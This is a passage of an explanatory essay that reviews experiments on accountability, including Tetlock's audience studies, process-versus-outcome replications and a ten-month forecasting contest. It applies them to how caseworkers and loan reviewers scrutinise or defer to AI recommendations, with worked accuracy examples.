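A 1987 experiment by Tetlock and Kim comes closer to measuring scrutiny. People who expected to justify their predictions of how others had answered a personality test were more accurate and had more realistic confidence in their predictions. But Tetlock and Mellers also cite a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and Boettger in which accountability made people more easily distracted by information barely relevant to the question. A caseworker who tries to anticipate every objection could overturn a sound refusal because of an irrelevant detail in the file. Reviewers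 who don't know their audience's views may therefore catch more errors but also overturn more sound decisions.

### Which audiences improve thinking

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock conclude that accountability is most likely to produce effortful, self-critical thinking when people learn about it before forming an opinion. They also describe the audience that people should expect:

- It has views that they do not know.
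- It cares about accuracy.
- It cares about how they reach a judgement more than about any particular result.
- It is reasonably well informed.
- It has a legitimate reason to ask.

Most supervisors would fail at least one of these conditions. A supervisor who has never calculated a claimant's income is not well informed, so the caseworker could satisfy them with a confident but empty explanation. A finance manager who wants to reduce spending on rent support cares about a particular result. The caseworker might know both people's views after a week in the job.

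People may resist an audience they consider illegitimate instead of trying to please it. In Beck's interview in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock adds that people need to respect the audience. Beck also quotes the review's warning that people who think an illegitimate audience wants to influence them may assert their own views more strongly or disengage from the task. A caseworker who thinks the auditor is spying for management might do either.

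Small differences in wording may affect how reviewers see their audience. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) contrast "we ask that you explain" with "you will be required to explain". The polite request may suggest a curious colleague, while the demand may suggest a prosecutor. They say that researchers have yet to investigate fully how such signals affect decisions, which is a reason to test the wording of an audit notice before relying on it.

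The conditions come from a review of many separate experiments, mostly on students, so an office may not need to meet all of them, and meeting them all may not be enough. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, present a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, has no effect, or makes bias worse. An office that made its reviewers more accountable without considering the audience could get any of these results.

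### Audiences at work

Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, tested accountability on professionals from several advertising agencies. They privately judged twelve adverts, saw market research on the adverts, and then predicted how much consumers would like each one. Brown varied how informative the research was and how accountable the professionals expected to be for their predictions.

When they were accountable, staff from research and client accounts, whose supervisors tend to favour numbers, gave the research more weight, while creative staff, whose colleagues value empathy and personal judgement, gave it less. When the research was uninformative, those who were accountable relied more on their own judgement, which suggests that they had read it carefully. Accountable participants also became more confident in their predictions, regardless of how accurate these were.

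Brown's participants knew which way of reaching a prediction their colleagues would respect, but not which prediction would please them, because the task was to predict what consumers would like. An audience's views about method can therefore distort a judgement even if the audience has no preferred answer. In the benefits office, a data team might expect caseworkers to trust the system's calculation, while experienced caseworkers might respect colleagues who follow their instinct about a claimant. A caseworker trying to meet either expectation would have little reason to open the bank statement.

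Brown's result about confidence is also a reason for caution in asking reviewers how sure they are, because an accountable caseworker may sincerely report high confidence in a wrong refusal.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a more recent study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines what professionals do when an AI system conflicts with their own sense of fairness. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

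Some professionals chose without AI. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but those participants followed it as often as others followed the fair one. Participants without AI tended to favour women, but those with the generic AI favoured men.

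Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they were not obeying it blindly. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always accepting the advice of either version of the AI, so someone who cared only about their pay had no reason to resist the discriminatory version.

Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed thirteen of the participants and held workshops with them. The professionals distinguished their own biases from those of their organisation and of society. They saw their job as representing their employer's perspective and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They wanted more guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they received no feedback on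 whether their decisions had been right.

These interviews fit Tetlock's model well. An employer is an audience with known interests, and people who see themselves as its representatives will tend to decide as they think it would. But thirteen volunteers are a small sample, and the experiment did not vary whom participants had to answer to, so it can't show that loyalty to an employer made people follow the discriminatory AI.

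Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, varied the audience indirectly. They asked 410 people online to imagine they owned a particular house and to estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, while others had to report it on a business loan application, where a loan officer might question it. After giving a first estimate, participants saw a figure 6% lower, from either a property website's algorithm or a human estate agent, and could revise their own.

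The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice).

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. With no information about the algorithm's accuracy, people deciding whether to sell gave its advice an average weight of 0.53, and people reporting to a lender gave it 0.72. At those weights, a participant who first valued a house at $300,000 would lower the valuation by about $9,500 when deciding whether to sell and by about $13,000 when reporting to a lender.

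Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted this result, but they suggest that an algorithm appeals to people who must report to others because it seems objective. They tested the idea on another 101 people, who had to report a value to a lender and could choose a human or an algorithm as their adviser. Among those told to aim for objectivity, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% of those told to aim for accuracy. The difference was only marginally significant. Participants tended to think that humans were more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error, so some people may choose the adviser that is easier to defend over the one they think is more likely to be right.

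Accountability may not make reviewers question AI output, because a caseworker's safest answer to an auditor might be that they followed an objective system. That would be consistent with experiments in which observers held decision-makers less responsible for a biased decision when an AI system had contributed to it.

There are other explanations for the loan result. The advice was always lower than the participant's own estimate, so people worried about appearing to inflate the value of their house had a reason to accept it, although this does not explain why the human agent's advice gained almost no weight (the reported averages imply about 0.57 for sellers and 0.58 for loan applicants). More seriously, selling a house and applying for a loan differ in more ways than having an audience, and loan applicants felt only slightly more pressure to justify using the advice (3.82 against 3.44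 on a seven-point scale). The extra reliance on the algorithm also disappeared when participants learned that 90% of its valuations were accurate. Sellers then gave it a weight of 0.65 and loan applicants 0.70, which suggests that how much people with an audience rely on the algorithm depends on what else they know about it.

### Can an employer hide what it wants?

A reviewer of AI decisions usually has a good idea of what the employer wants, which is to save time by having people agree with the system in most cases. Approving the output satisfies both motives in Tetlock's model, because it pleases the employer and takes almost no effort. Patil and colleagues point out that organisations generally have established norms, which laboratory experiments on accountability often leave out. If so, the most promising condition in Tetlock's experiments, an audience whose views are unknown, may be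 the hardest for an office to create.

This objection is right about many offices, but a known view does harm only when it lets the caseworker tell which decision the audience will like without looking at the evidence. If the caseworker knows that the supervisor wants the correct decision on each file, and will reopen the file to find it, the caseworker can please the supervisor only by checking. An employer can therefore be open about wanting accuracy without revealing which decision it will like, unless it also ranks caseworkers by how many files they close.

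Hiding the audience's views is different from hiding who the audience is. In the 1989 experiment, all the accountable participants expected to talk to a stranger, but their thoughts became clearly more complex only when they didn't know the stranger's politics. An anonymous auditor is therefore still an audience with known views if reviewers believe the auditor favours the AI.

Not knowing the audience's views is also different from not knowing whether anyone will check. Tetlock and colleagues told accountable participants that the conversation would take place, so their results do not show what happens when there is only a small chance of one. When an office audits 5% of files, caseworkers do not know whether they will face questions, but if the auditor always sides with the system, they can approve everything without risking criticism.

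Drawing auditors at random hides their identity, but it hides their views only if the auditors disagree with one another. If nine out of ten auditors are happy with any approval, a caseworker who rubber-stamps everything will satisfy the auditor 90% of the time. Auditors who disagreed more would be harder to predict, but caseworkers might then see the result as luck and stop respecting the audit.

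Outside auditors do not share the employer's interest in speed, at least if the employer does not choose and pay them, but they may have interests of their own. A caseworker who answers to a charity that represents claimants could please it by overturning more refusals, including correct ones. Tetlock and Mellers discuss a similar choice for intelligence agencies. Analysts who depend on politicians' approval may tell them what they want to hear, while fully independent analysts may start writing only for each other and ignore what politicians legitimately need. An outside auditor who knows nothing about how a benefits office works could likewise demand explanations that have little to do with whether a claim is sound.

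An office could also have the auditor decide each file without seeing the AI's recommendation. This would stop the auditor from deferring to the system and make "the system recommended it" a weaker excuse. But the caseworker can still see the recommendation, and if the system is right 95% of the time, it usually predicts what a competent auditor will conclude. If an auditor who never makes a mistake rechecks ten random files a month, a caseworker who approves everything would get through about 60% of months without a disagreement. Seeded errors would make the recommendation a less reliable guide to the auditor's conclusion.

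Another approach is to give the reviewer two audiences that want opposite things. Sluga discusses this remedy for staff appraisals, where managers tend to rate generously if they must justify their ratings to the people they rate. Some companies add a calibration committee, which compares ratings across managers and has no reason to want them all high. In the benefits office, the caseworker could answer to both the finance manager and an adviser who represents claimants. The manager would prefer refusals and the adviser approvals, so the caseworker's best defence to both would be a decision that the documents support.

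This works only if both audiences matter to the caseworker. If the finance manager decides on promotions and the claimants' adviser can only write letters, the caseworker will probably treat the finance manager as the real audience. Brown's advertising staff leaned towards their own departments' ways of thinking even in a simulated meeting of several departments. Tetlock also warned in the interview with Beck that answering to too many audiences can cause "analysis paralysis". A caseworker who cannot please everyone may pass difficult files to a colleague or leave them until somebody complains.

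Tetlock's experiments provide direct evidence for hiding the audience's views and for telling people early that they will have to justify themselves. The experiments did not vary whether the audience was a random auditor, an outsider or someone who had not seen a machine's recommendation, and no participant had to answer to two audiences at once. An office that wants to try one of these arrangements could start with a cheaper, better-supported change. It could tell caseworkers before they open a file that someone may ask about it, and have them record what the documents show before they decide whether to approve.

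## Answering for how the decision was made

Process accountability means being judged on how one reached a decision. In the pure form that Patil and colleagues describe, the result hardly counts. A caseworker who opened the bank statement, redid the sum and still misread the back payment could be judged well, while one who approved a correct refusal without looking would be judged badly. Outcome accountability, which means being judged on how the decision turned out, would reverse both judgments. Most real systems mix the two.

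Process accountability appeals to supervisors of human review of AI because, when the system is right, they can tell a careful reviewer from a rubber-stamper only by asking how each decided. Early experiments also favoured it, but attempts to repeat them have been much less encouraging. The kind of process accountability that did well in the laboratory also differs from the kind most offices would introduce.

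### How experimenters create it

Before the task begins, researchers tell participants that they will later have to describe, explain or justify their approach in writing or in an interview.

A typical version comes from *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011). According to Sluga, who later reused the instructions, participants played a marketing manager and predicted how popular various phones for older people would be. The process group learned that one of the phones would appear again at the end, that they would have to justify how they could work out its popularity, and that only the quality of their argument would count. The outcome group learned that only the accuracy of their predictions would count. In both groups, a few randomly chosen people could earn a bonus that depended on their evaluation.

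The instructions did not tell the process group what a good argument would look like. This matters a great deal for offices, because they usually tell their staff what good work looks like.

Most of these experiments also compare process accountability with outcome accountability rather than with no accountability. If the process group does better, explaining their decisions may have helped them, or being judged on results may have harmed the outcome group. A benefits office whose caseworkers currently answer to no one needs to know which explanation is right.

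### Why it might work

The fairness argument for judging reviewers on their process is that they control it but not everything that determines the result. A caseworker can open a bank statement but can't stop a claimant from forging one. Patil and colleagues report that supporters of this approach think judging people on results they can't control rewards the lucky and punishes the unlucky.

Luck can hide the difference between good and bad reviewers. Of the 1,000 benefits decisions in the earlier example, the careful reviewer ended with 39 wrong and the one who always agreed with the AI ended with 50. If each handled a separate batch of 100 such files, the careful reviewer would finish with more wrong decisions about 29% of the time, and a manager who looked only at results would rate the wrong reviewer higher.

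Judging the process also produces more useful feedback. A caseworker can learn what to do differently from "You didn't open the bank statement", but not from "three of your decisions were wrong". Patil and colleagues describe a similar argument in healthcare, where clinicians often can't control what happens to a patient but can change the steps they take.

Psychologists have also proposed that process accountability improves thinking itself. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) suggested that people judged on results feel more stress, which makes their thinking rigid, whereas people judged on process can relax as long as they use a method they can defend. The evidence so far does not support this explanation. According to Sluga, only one study in this literature, by Häusser and colleagues, had measured stress, and stress levels were about the same under both kinds of accountability.

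Another proposal is that people who expect to explain their reasoning look at more information and weigh it more carefully. This proposal has more support, although the evidence is mixed, and it matters most for getting a reviewer to open the bank statement.

### What the early experiments found

Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation strategies* (1992) is about escalating commitment, the tendency to keep putting more money into a failing project. Participants who had to answer for their decision strategies invested less in the failing project than those who had to answer for results. Being judged on results tended to make people invest more. Simonson and Staw called process accountability a "potent deescalation technique". A reviewer of AI decisions rarely has an investment to defend, but one who has approved fifty similar recommendations that morning may be reluctant to admit that the next one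 is wrong.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to judge probabilities in a legal setting. Those who expected to justify their method gave more accurate probabilities than those judged on accuracy. Sluga suggests this may be because the group judged on accuracy was competing for prizes that went to the five most accurate people. Someone who wants to finish in the top five may do better by gambling on extreme answers than by giving sensible ones. The researchers also excluded a comparatively large number of people from this group for failing a check on the instructions, which could have biased the comparison.

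The process group in that experiment took irrelevant information into account more often, according to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017), but did not look at more information per judgement. A caseworker who has to write an explanation might similarly put weight on a misspelt address because it gives them something to say.

De Langhe and colleagues found that process accountability improved predictions in one version of their phone task but not in another. It helped in the elemental version, where each feature, such as colour or size, added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity. It did not help in the configural version, where the effect of one feature depended on the others. Their explanation is that process accountability encourages people to work out what each feature contributes, which helps only if the contributions simply add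 up.

A benefits claim can involve both kinds of judgement. Adding up payslips is elemental. Interpreting a large deposit is closer to configural, because the same deposit counts as income if an employer sent it but not if the claimant moved it from another account. If the laboratory result carries over, asking caseworkers to explain how they reached a decision would help more with adding up payslips than with interpreting the deposit. It would also help some caseworkers more than others, since by Sluga's account the benefit came from participants who were less able or less inclined to think analytically.

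Dalla Via and colleagues (2019) used an eye-tracker to test whether people search harder for information when they are judged on how they decide. Participants acted as managers and decided how much to invest. According to Rotterdam School of Management's summary of the study, one group was evaluated only on how close they came to the best amount, while the other had to justify their decision in writing and knew that the quality of their reasoning would count. The group that had to justify their decision moved their eyes between pieces of information more often and made better decisions.

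Half the participants in each group also saw a diagram showing how one aspect of performance affected the next. Among people who had the diagram, the process and outcome groups made similarly good decisions. The diagram strongly improved decisions overall, even though it simplified the real relationships. This suggests an office could get some of the same benefit by improving the caseworker's screen. If caseworkers can easily see which deposits the AI system counted as monthly income, they may need less pressure to find out.

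Two other studies examined tasks that resemble review. Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) had people watch recorded job interviews and predict how well the candidates would perform. Those who had to answer for their process predicted more accurately, and an assistant who secretly observed them rated them as more attentive. Kim and Trotman (2015) studied auditors, whose profession requires them to question what a company tells them. Auditors who answered for their process showed more of this professional scepticism than those who answered for outcomes.

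A more sceptical reviewer may overrule the system more readily without being any better at spotting its errors, so the auditing result may not show the improvement an office wants from its reviewers.

### Attempts to repeat the results

A systematic review by Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) included 266 accountability experiments published up to 2016. Yet Sluga found that almost no independent team had repeated a comparison of process and outcome accountability. The few attempts since then have mostly found little or nothing.

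Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, tested what happens when people must answer for both process and outcome. Their first experiment followed Simonson and Staw's materials and procedure as closely as possible, and neither kind of accountability had any effect. Their second experiment used more participants and a stronger form of accountability than the original, and again found no effect.

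The proposed remedy for escalation failed, but people may still put more money into failing projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Barry Staw's original 1976 experiment on personal responsibility and escalation.

*Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* proposes that process accountability first makes people consider information more fairly and only later makes them stop investing. If so, an experiment could miss the benefit by measuring it too soon. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the procedure that had produced the effect in 1992, so a delay does not easily explain why the effect disappeared.

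The benefit in judgement tasks has also been hard to reproduce. According to Sluga, the second experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues included de Langhe's task too, and accountability had no significant effect there either. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen ran two experiments to test whether having to justify their process makes people rely less on memories of similar cases and more on rules. They expected that this might hurt performance in configural tasks and help in elemental ones. Having to justify the process changed neither how people judged nor how accurate they were.

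Sluga repeated the elemental phone task at the university where de Langhe's team had worked, using materials that one of the original researchers had checked. The process group again made more accurate predictions, but the difference was about half as large as before and too uncertain to rule out no effect. The process group also knew a little more about which features mattered. They may have spent longer on each prediction, but on average by less than half a second.

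Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how systematically they had approached the task. The process group's average score matched the original study's to one decimal place, but the gap between the groups shrank because the outcome group scored higher than before. This supports the worry that some of the apparent benefit of explaining oneself may have come from the outcome group doing poorly, which can vary from one experiment to the next.

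In another of Sluga's experiments, the outcome group did better. Business students played geologists choosing which of three sites to drill for oil. They could run up to six tests on the sites, and they knew how often each test had been right in the past. They made 160 choices in four blocks, and from the second block on, they learned after each choice whether it was correct.

Accountability in this experiment resembled an office audit. Each student had a "manager", another participant recruited online. The process group's managers would read the student's explanation and look at a sample of choices, along with the tests the student had run and their results, but would not see whether the choices were right. The outcome group's managers would see only whether the sampled choices were right. Students whose manager rated them highly could win a bonus.

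Sluga built two versions of the task. In one, the best strategy was to weigh all the tests together, and in the other it was to follow the single most reliable test that distinguished between the sites. The outcome group was slightly more accurate in both versions, and by the last block its members were also more likely to have settled on the better strategy. Earlier research had suggested that process accountability would help in the first version, by making people consider everything, and hurt only in the second.

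The process group wrote much longer explanations but did not clearly search more widely. But the experiment could easily have missed a difference, because each test took only a click and both groups ran most of them. In a benefits office, opening another document takes time that a caseworker could spend on the next file, so accountability could have a larger effect on how much people look at.

The students also received feedback on every choice, which reviewers of AI decisions often lack. People judged on results can use such feedback to learn which strategy works. A caseworker who never hears what happened to a refused claimant cannot learn this way, so the experiment gives little reason to judge caseworkers on outcomes. It does show that demanding explanations can fail to improve accuracy even when the explanations get longer.

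A third experiment suggests that having to explain an approach might even get in the way of solving the problem. Sluga asked 163 people to correct false sums in Roman numerals by moving a single matchstick. The process group's bonus depended on how clearly and fully they described their approach, not on how many sums they corrected. They gave up early without offering a solution more often than the other groups did. This is only a hint, because the process and outcome groups did not reliably differ in how many problems they solved. But a caseworker who knows that the audit covers the written rationale might similarly put effort into the rationale instead of the file.

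Sluga concludes that the differences between the two kinds of accountability were "small, variable, and just as likely to favor outcome accountability". The conflict with earlier research has several possible explanations. Each kind of accountability may suit particular tasks, or Sluga's instructions may have been too weak to matter to participants. The effects may also have always depended heavily on context, while researchers and journals published results that favoured process accountability more readily than other results. Sluga finds this last explanation credible enough to justify looking for unpublished studies, but accepts that the others may account for some of the conflict.

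Longer studies may give different results again. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, which reports a long-running forecasting experiment, notes that nearly all earlier work used single sessions, which gave people little chance to learn. But on the present evidence, an office should not expect to make its reviewers more accurate just by telling them they will have to explain their reasoning.

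### Why employees may respond differently

Patil and colleagues had already questioned in 2014 whether the laboratory results would apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people in the process group did not know what their evaluator would consider a good way to decide. They had to find an approach that would satisfy almost anyone, which encouraged them to think carefully and consider several sides. People in the outcome group often did know the standard, because researchers told them their answers would be compared with those of experts or a statistical model. The experiments therefore varied both whether people answered for process or outcome and whether they knew how the evaluator would judge them.

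Employees usually know what counts as a good process. At the benefits office, new caseworkers learn the manual in training, and colleagues show them which parts the supervisor cares about. A caseworker who must justify a refusal can say they followed the manual, and need not think about whether the refusal is right. In terms of Tetlock's social contingency model, the caseworker knows the audience's views about method, so agreeing with them is the easiest way to win approval.

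This is not necessarily a problem if the office's procedure is good. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, examined the opposite mistakes of sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. By Sluga's account, they told participants that their company considered a particular decision rule correct. People who answered for their process did better than people who answered for outcomes when the rule suited the task, but worse when it suited the task badly, because they kept following it.

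The quality of the official procedure is therefore crucial when people review AI decisions. Suppose the manual says that staff should accept the system's income figure unless the claimant has disputed it. A caseworker who follows this rule will approve the refusal based on the back payment, and will be able to show any auditor that they followed the procedure. A stricter audit would only make caseworkers follow the bad rule more closely.

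Patil and colleagues also suspect that the experiments showed the process group more respect. People in that group typically expected an interview about their reasoning, which may have made them feel that their opinions mattered. People in the outcome group often expected only a bonus for good results, or a conversation about why they had succeeded or failed. Some of the benefit of process accountability may have come from feeling respected. A manager could easily convey disrespect instead, for example by demanding explanations only from caseworkers whose competence they doubt. Patil and colleagues expect process accountability to work less well in that case.

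Neither criticism explains why the replications failed. Sluga deliberately used open-ended process accountability, in which nobody tells participants what a good approach is, and still found only small and inconsistent effects. An office that prescribes the approach has even less reason to expect accountability to help, unless the approach it prescribes is very good.

### Two forms for the same refusal

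Suppose a man applies to a bank for a loan to replace his van. The bank's AI system recommends refusing him because his existing debts are too high. It has counted a car loan that he finished repaying in March, because the credit file it used is out of date. His bank statements show the last payment. A reviewer has to approve, change or reject the refusal, and the bank wants the reviewer to answer for how they decide. It could use either of these forms:

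| | Tick-box form | Evidence-against form |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks | Tick to confirm: "I have read the recommendation", "I have reviewed the documents", "The decision follows lending policy" | "What is the strongest evidence in the documents against this recommendation? Say where you found it." |
| What a reviewer can enter without opening the bank statements | Everything | "None", or a guess |
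| What a supervisor can learn from it later | That the reviewer ticked the boxes | Whether the reviewer's answer fits the documents |

Both forms hold the reviewer accountable for process, but the tick-box form makes the acceptable answer obvious. A reviewer who found the March payment and one who never opened the statements could both tick every box, although the first would overturn the refusal. If the system had been right, their forms and decisions would have been identical. The boxes also closely resemble an instruction to verify, which made no difference to Skitka's flight crews.

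The second form doesn't tell the reviewer what to write. They know the bank wants evidence, but they have to look through this man's documents to find it. If they read the statements, the final car payment is a likely answer. The question should also come before the button that approves or rejects the refusal. Tetlock's 1989 results on commitment suggest that a reviewer who has already approved the refusal may look for evidence that is easy to dismiss.

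None of the experiments described here compared forms like these. The case for the second form is inferred from Tetlock's work on audiences with unknown views and from Patil and colleagues' criticism of the laboratory studies. The failed replications suggest a modest benefit at best. Sluga tested accountability on professional loan officers, who chose between pairs of loan applications, but the study had too few officers to give a clear result. They typically looked at nearly all the information anyway. However, they had no machine recommendation, so they could not have finished the task by agreeing with one.

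Asking for evidence against the AI could also make reviewers too willing to overrule it. Suppose such a form led the careful reviewer in the benefits example to catch 40 wrong decisions instead of 30, but also to overturn 40 sound ones instead of 19. Accuracy would fall from 96.1% to 95%, the same as approving everything. A bank might still accept this loss of accuracy if wrongly refusing a loan did more harm than wrongly granting one, but it should make that choice knowingly.

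Someone would also have to read the completed forms, or reviewers would soon learn that "none found" is enough. Even with a conscientious supervisor, reviewers may discover after a few hundred files that a sentence about the applicant's steady income always passes. They would then know the acceptable answer again and could answer the open question without scrutinizing the decision.

A checklist can work better when the bank already knows what tends to go wrong. If the system often relies on old credit files, the form could require the reviewer to enter the date of the latest payment on each debt, taken from the bank statements. Reviewers could not get those dates from the AI's summary, and entering them would expose the mistake in this man's case. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers found that process accountability does well when the rule suits the task, as this one would. The checklist would not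 catch errors the bank has not yet discovered, so the form would still need the open question.

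## Answering for how the decision turned out

A reviewer can fill in a well-designed form and still get the decision wrong. Under outcome accountability, the audience judges the reviewer only by how the decision turned out. Sometimes the audience asks the reviewer to explain a bad result. In the purer version, it asks for no explanation, and the reviewer receives a bonus, a ranking or a fine based on the result alone.

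A caseworker whose manager asks about a wrong refusal can answer that the system recommended it, and the manager may accept this. That excuse doesn't help if the caseworker automatically loses part of a bonus for every wrong decision. But a caseworker who checked everything and was fooled by a forged bank statement loses the money too, although a chance to explain would have cleared them.

### The case for judging results

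The woman who needs help with her rent cares whether the refusal was right, not whether the caseworker followed the manual. Results are also harder to fake than paperwork. A caseworker can write a persuasive rationale without opening the bank statement, but no rationale will turn a wrong refusal into a right one. (They could still improve their record by picking easy files, so a fair comparison has to allow for difficulty.)

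People who answer for results are also free to find methods that the rules don't include. For example, a caseworker might notice that the AI system often miscalculates the income of people who are paid every two weeks, because in some months they receive three payslips. The manual doesn't mention this, so the caseworker has a reason to look at those files first only if they answer for results rather than for following the manual.

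The usual objection is that a demand for results gives no guidance on how to get them. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared such a demand to shouting "get a hit" to a baseball batter. A caseworker told only to "make fewer mistakes" needs to see many results before they can work out what to change.

### A ten-month forecasting contest

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, by Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, reports an experiment that lasted almost ten months, from August 2014 to June 2015. The experiment was part of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The 1,850 volunteers, nearly all graduates, could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. They gave probabilities and could revise them until the answer was known.

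Everyone in the main experiment took a 90-minute course in forecasting methods, such as looking up how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability:

- The outcome group heard that only accuracy mattered. They received a score each time one of their questions was settled, about three times a month.
- The process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it depended on habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated how useful the participant's written explanations were and how well they applied the course.
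- The third group had mixed accountability, which means answering for both process and outcome. The researchers called it hybrid and gave the two parts equal weight.

A fourth set of forecasters, on a separate platform, answered to no one.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. On a question with two possible answers, someone who gave the correct answer a probability of *p* scores

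(1 − *p*)² + (0 − (1 − *p*))² = 2(1 − *p*)².

A forecaster who was 75% sure of the correct answer therefore scores 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Same score as always giving the correct answer | How often an explanation led a reader to revise a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
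| Process | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |

Outcome accountability beat process accountability by 0.23 standard deviations, and mixed accountability beat process accountability by 0.15. Both effects are small by the usual conventions, and both come from averaging the forecasts within each group. Individual forecasters in the outcome group were only slightly more accurate than those in the process group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers used absolute instead of squared error. Individuals in the mixed group did about as well as those in the outcome group.

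Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones. A single-session experiment would have missed this difference.

The forecasters who answered to no one did much worse. Their average forecast scored 0.411, against 0.282 for a comparison group with outcome accountability, a difference of 0.49 standard deviations. This is the largest effect in the study but the least trustworthy, because, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, they did not randomly assign people to the no-accountability group, whose members also received no training and no feedback. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, since untrained forecasters with outcome accountability did as well as trained ones, but the lack of feedback might explain much of it.

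Process accountability did better at spreading knowledge because the process group's explanations were the ones that most often persuaded other forecasters to revise their predictions. Revisions prompted by an explanation improved accuracy 85% of the time, but those prompted by the process group helped no more than those prompted by the outcome group.

Scoring reviewers on good habits may not make them more accurate. In all three groups, the forecasters who reported using the course's methods more often were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use those methods was the least accurate. Chang and colleagues had expected people who answer for process to stick to the recommended methods and be slower to discover better ones. In a benefits office, the caseworkers who open the most documents may well be the most accurate, but a bonus for opening documents would not necessarily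 make the others more accurate.

Mixed accountability looks like the best compromise, since it sacrificed little accuracy and kept most of the benefit to readers. Earlier research had suggested that people with two competing goals tend to drop one, but that didn't obviously happen here. However, the researchers tested only one weighting and one version of each kind of accountability. More people also dropped out under process accountability, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. Among those working alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group.

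### Results that never arrive

The contest suited outcome accountability unusually well. Participants faced more than 130 questions, each with a clear answer within months, and the outcome group received a score for every one. Chang and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results would hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback. The forecasters were also not reviewing a machine's recommendations.

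Some reviews of AI decisions do share these features. When a reviewer releases a card payment that an AI system has flagged as fraud, the cardholder will usually notice within weeks if the payment was fraudulent. Someone who adjusts an AI system's forecast of how much bread a supermarket will sell finds out the next day whether the adjustment made the forecast more accurate.

Lending is much less suitable, because the bank never observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If the reviewer wrongly upholds the refusal of the man who wants to replace his van, the man goes elsewhere and the bank never learns of the mistake. But if the reviewer overturns the refusal and the man stops paying, the default is visible to everyone.

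An AI might recommend refusing 100 loan applicants, 30 of whom would have repaid. One reviewer approves all 100 refusals. Another overturns 20, and 15 of those borrowers repay while five default. The second reviewer has made ten fewer mistakes, but a bank that counts bad loans will record five against them and none against the first reviewer. The bank could also give credit for the 15 good loans, but it still could not see the 30 good customers whom the first reviewer turned away, so reviewers judged on visible results would learn to refuse applicants.

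A benefits office has a similar problem, since it mainly hears about wrong refusals from the few claimants who complain. To find out more, the bank could lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, and accept some losses. The benefits office could have an experienced official redo a random sample of files from the original documents. Caseworkers would then answer for whether they agreed with that official, which is a good substitute for the true result only if the official is usually right.

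### When the AI is right more often than the reviewer

Even with perfect feedback, holding reviewers accountable for outcomes may not make them scrutinize the AI's decisions, because agreeing with the AI may be the best way to get good results.

Suppose an AI system is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases, a reviewer working alone is right in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will disagree in 230 of 1,000 cases. The AI will be right in 190 of these (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.20), or about 83%, and the reviewer in 40 (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80).

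In reality, the reviewer's and the AI's mistakes are probably related, because some files are hard for everyone. That strengthens the case for deferring to the AI. Even in the best case for the reviewer, where they are right about all 50 cases the AI gets wrong, the AI would still be right in 80% of disagreements.

A reviewer who answers for results should therefore defer unless they can tell in which disagreements the AI is more likely to be wrong. The table shows the results of four policies. The second assumes the reviewer feels confident in half of the disagreements where they are right and a fifth of those where they are wrong. The third assumes they find a document contradicting the AI in 30 of the 40 cases where the AI is wrong, and misread a document in 10 of the 190 where it is right.

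| When the reviewer overrides the AI | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| When they feel confident | 20 | 38 | 93.2% |
| When a document contradicts the AI | 30 | 10 | 97.0% |
| Whenever they disagree | 40 | 190 | 80.0% |

The reviewer's confidence is useful evidence, since it is 2.5 times as common when they are right as when they are wrong. But the AI starts with odds of 190 to 40 in its favour, so evidence justifies an override only if it is more than 4.75 times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. The contradicting document exceeds that threshold, at about 14 times.

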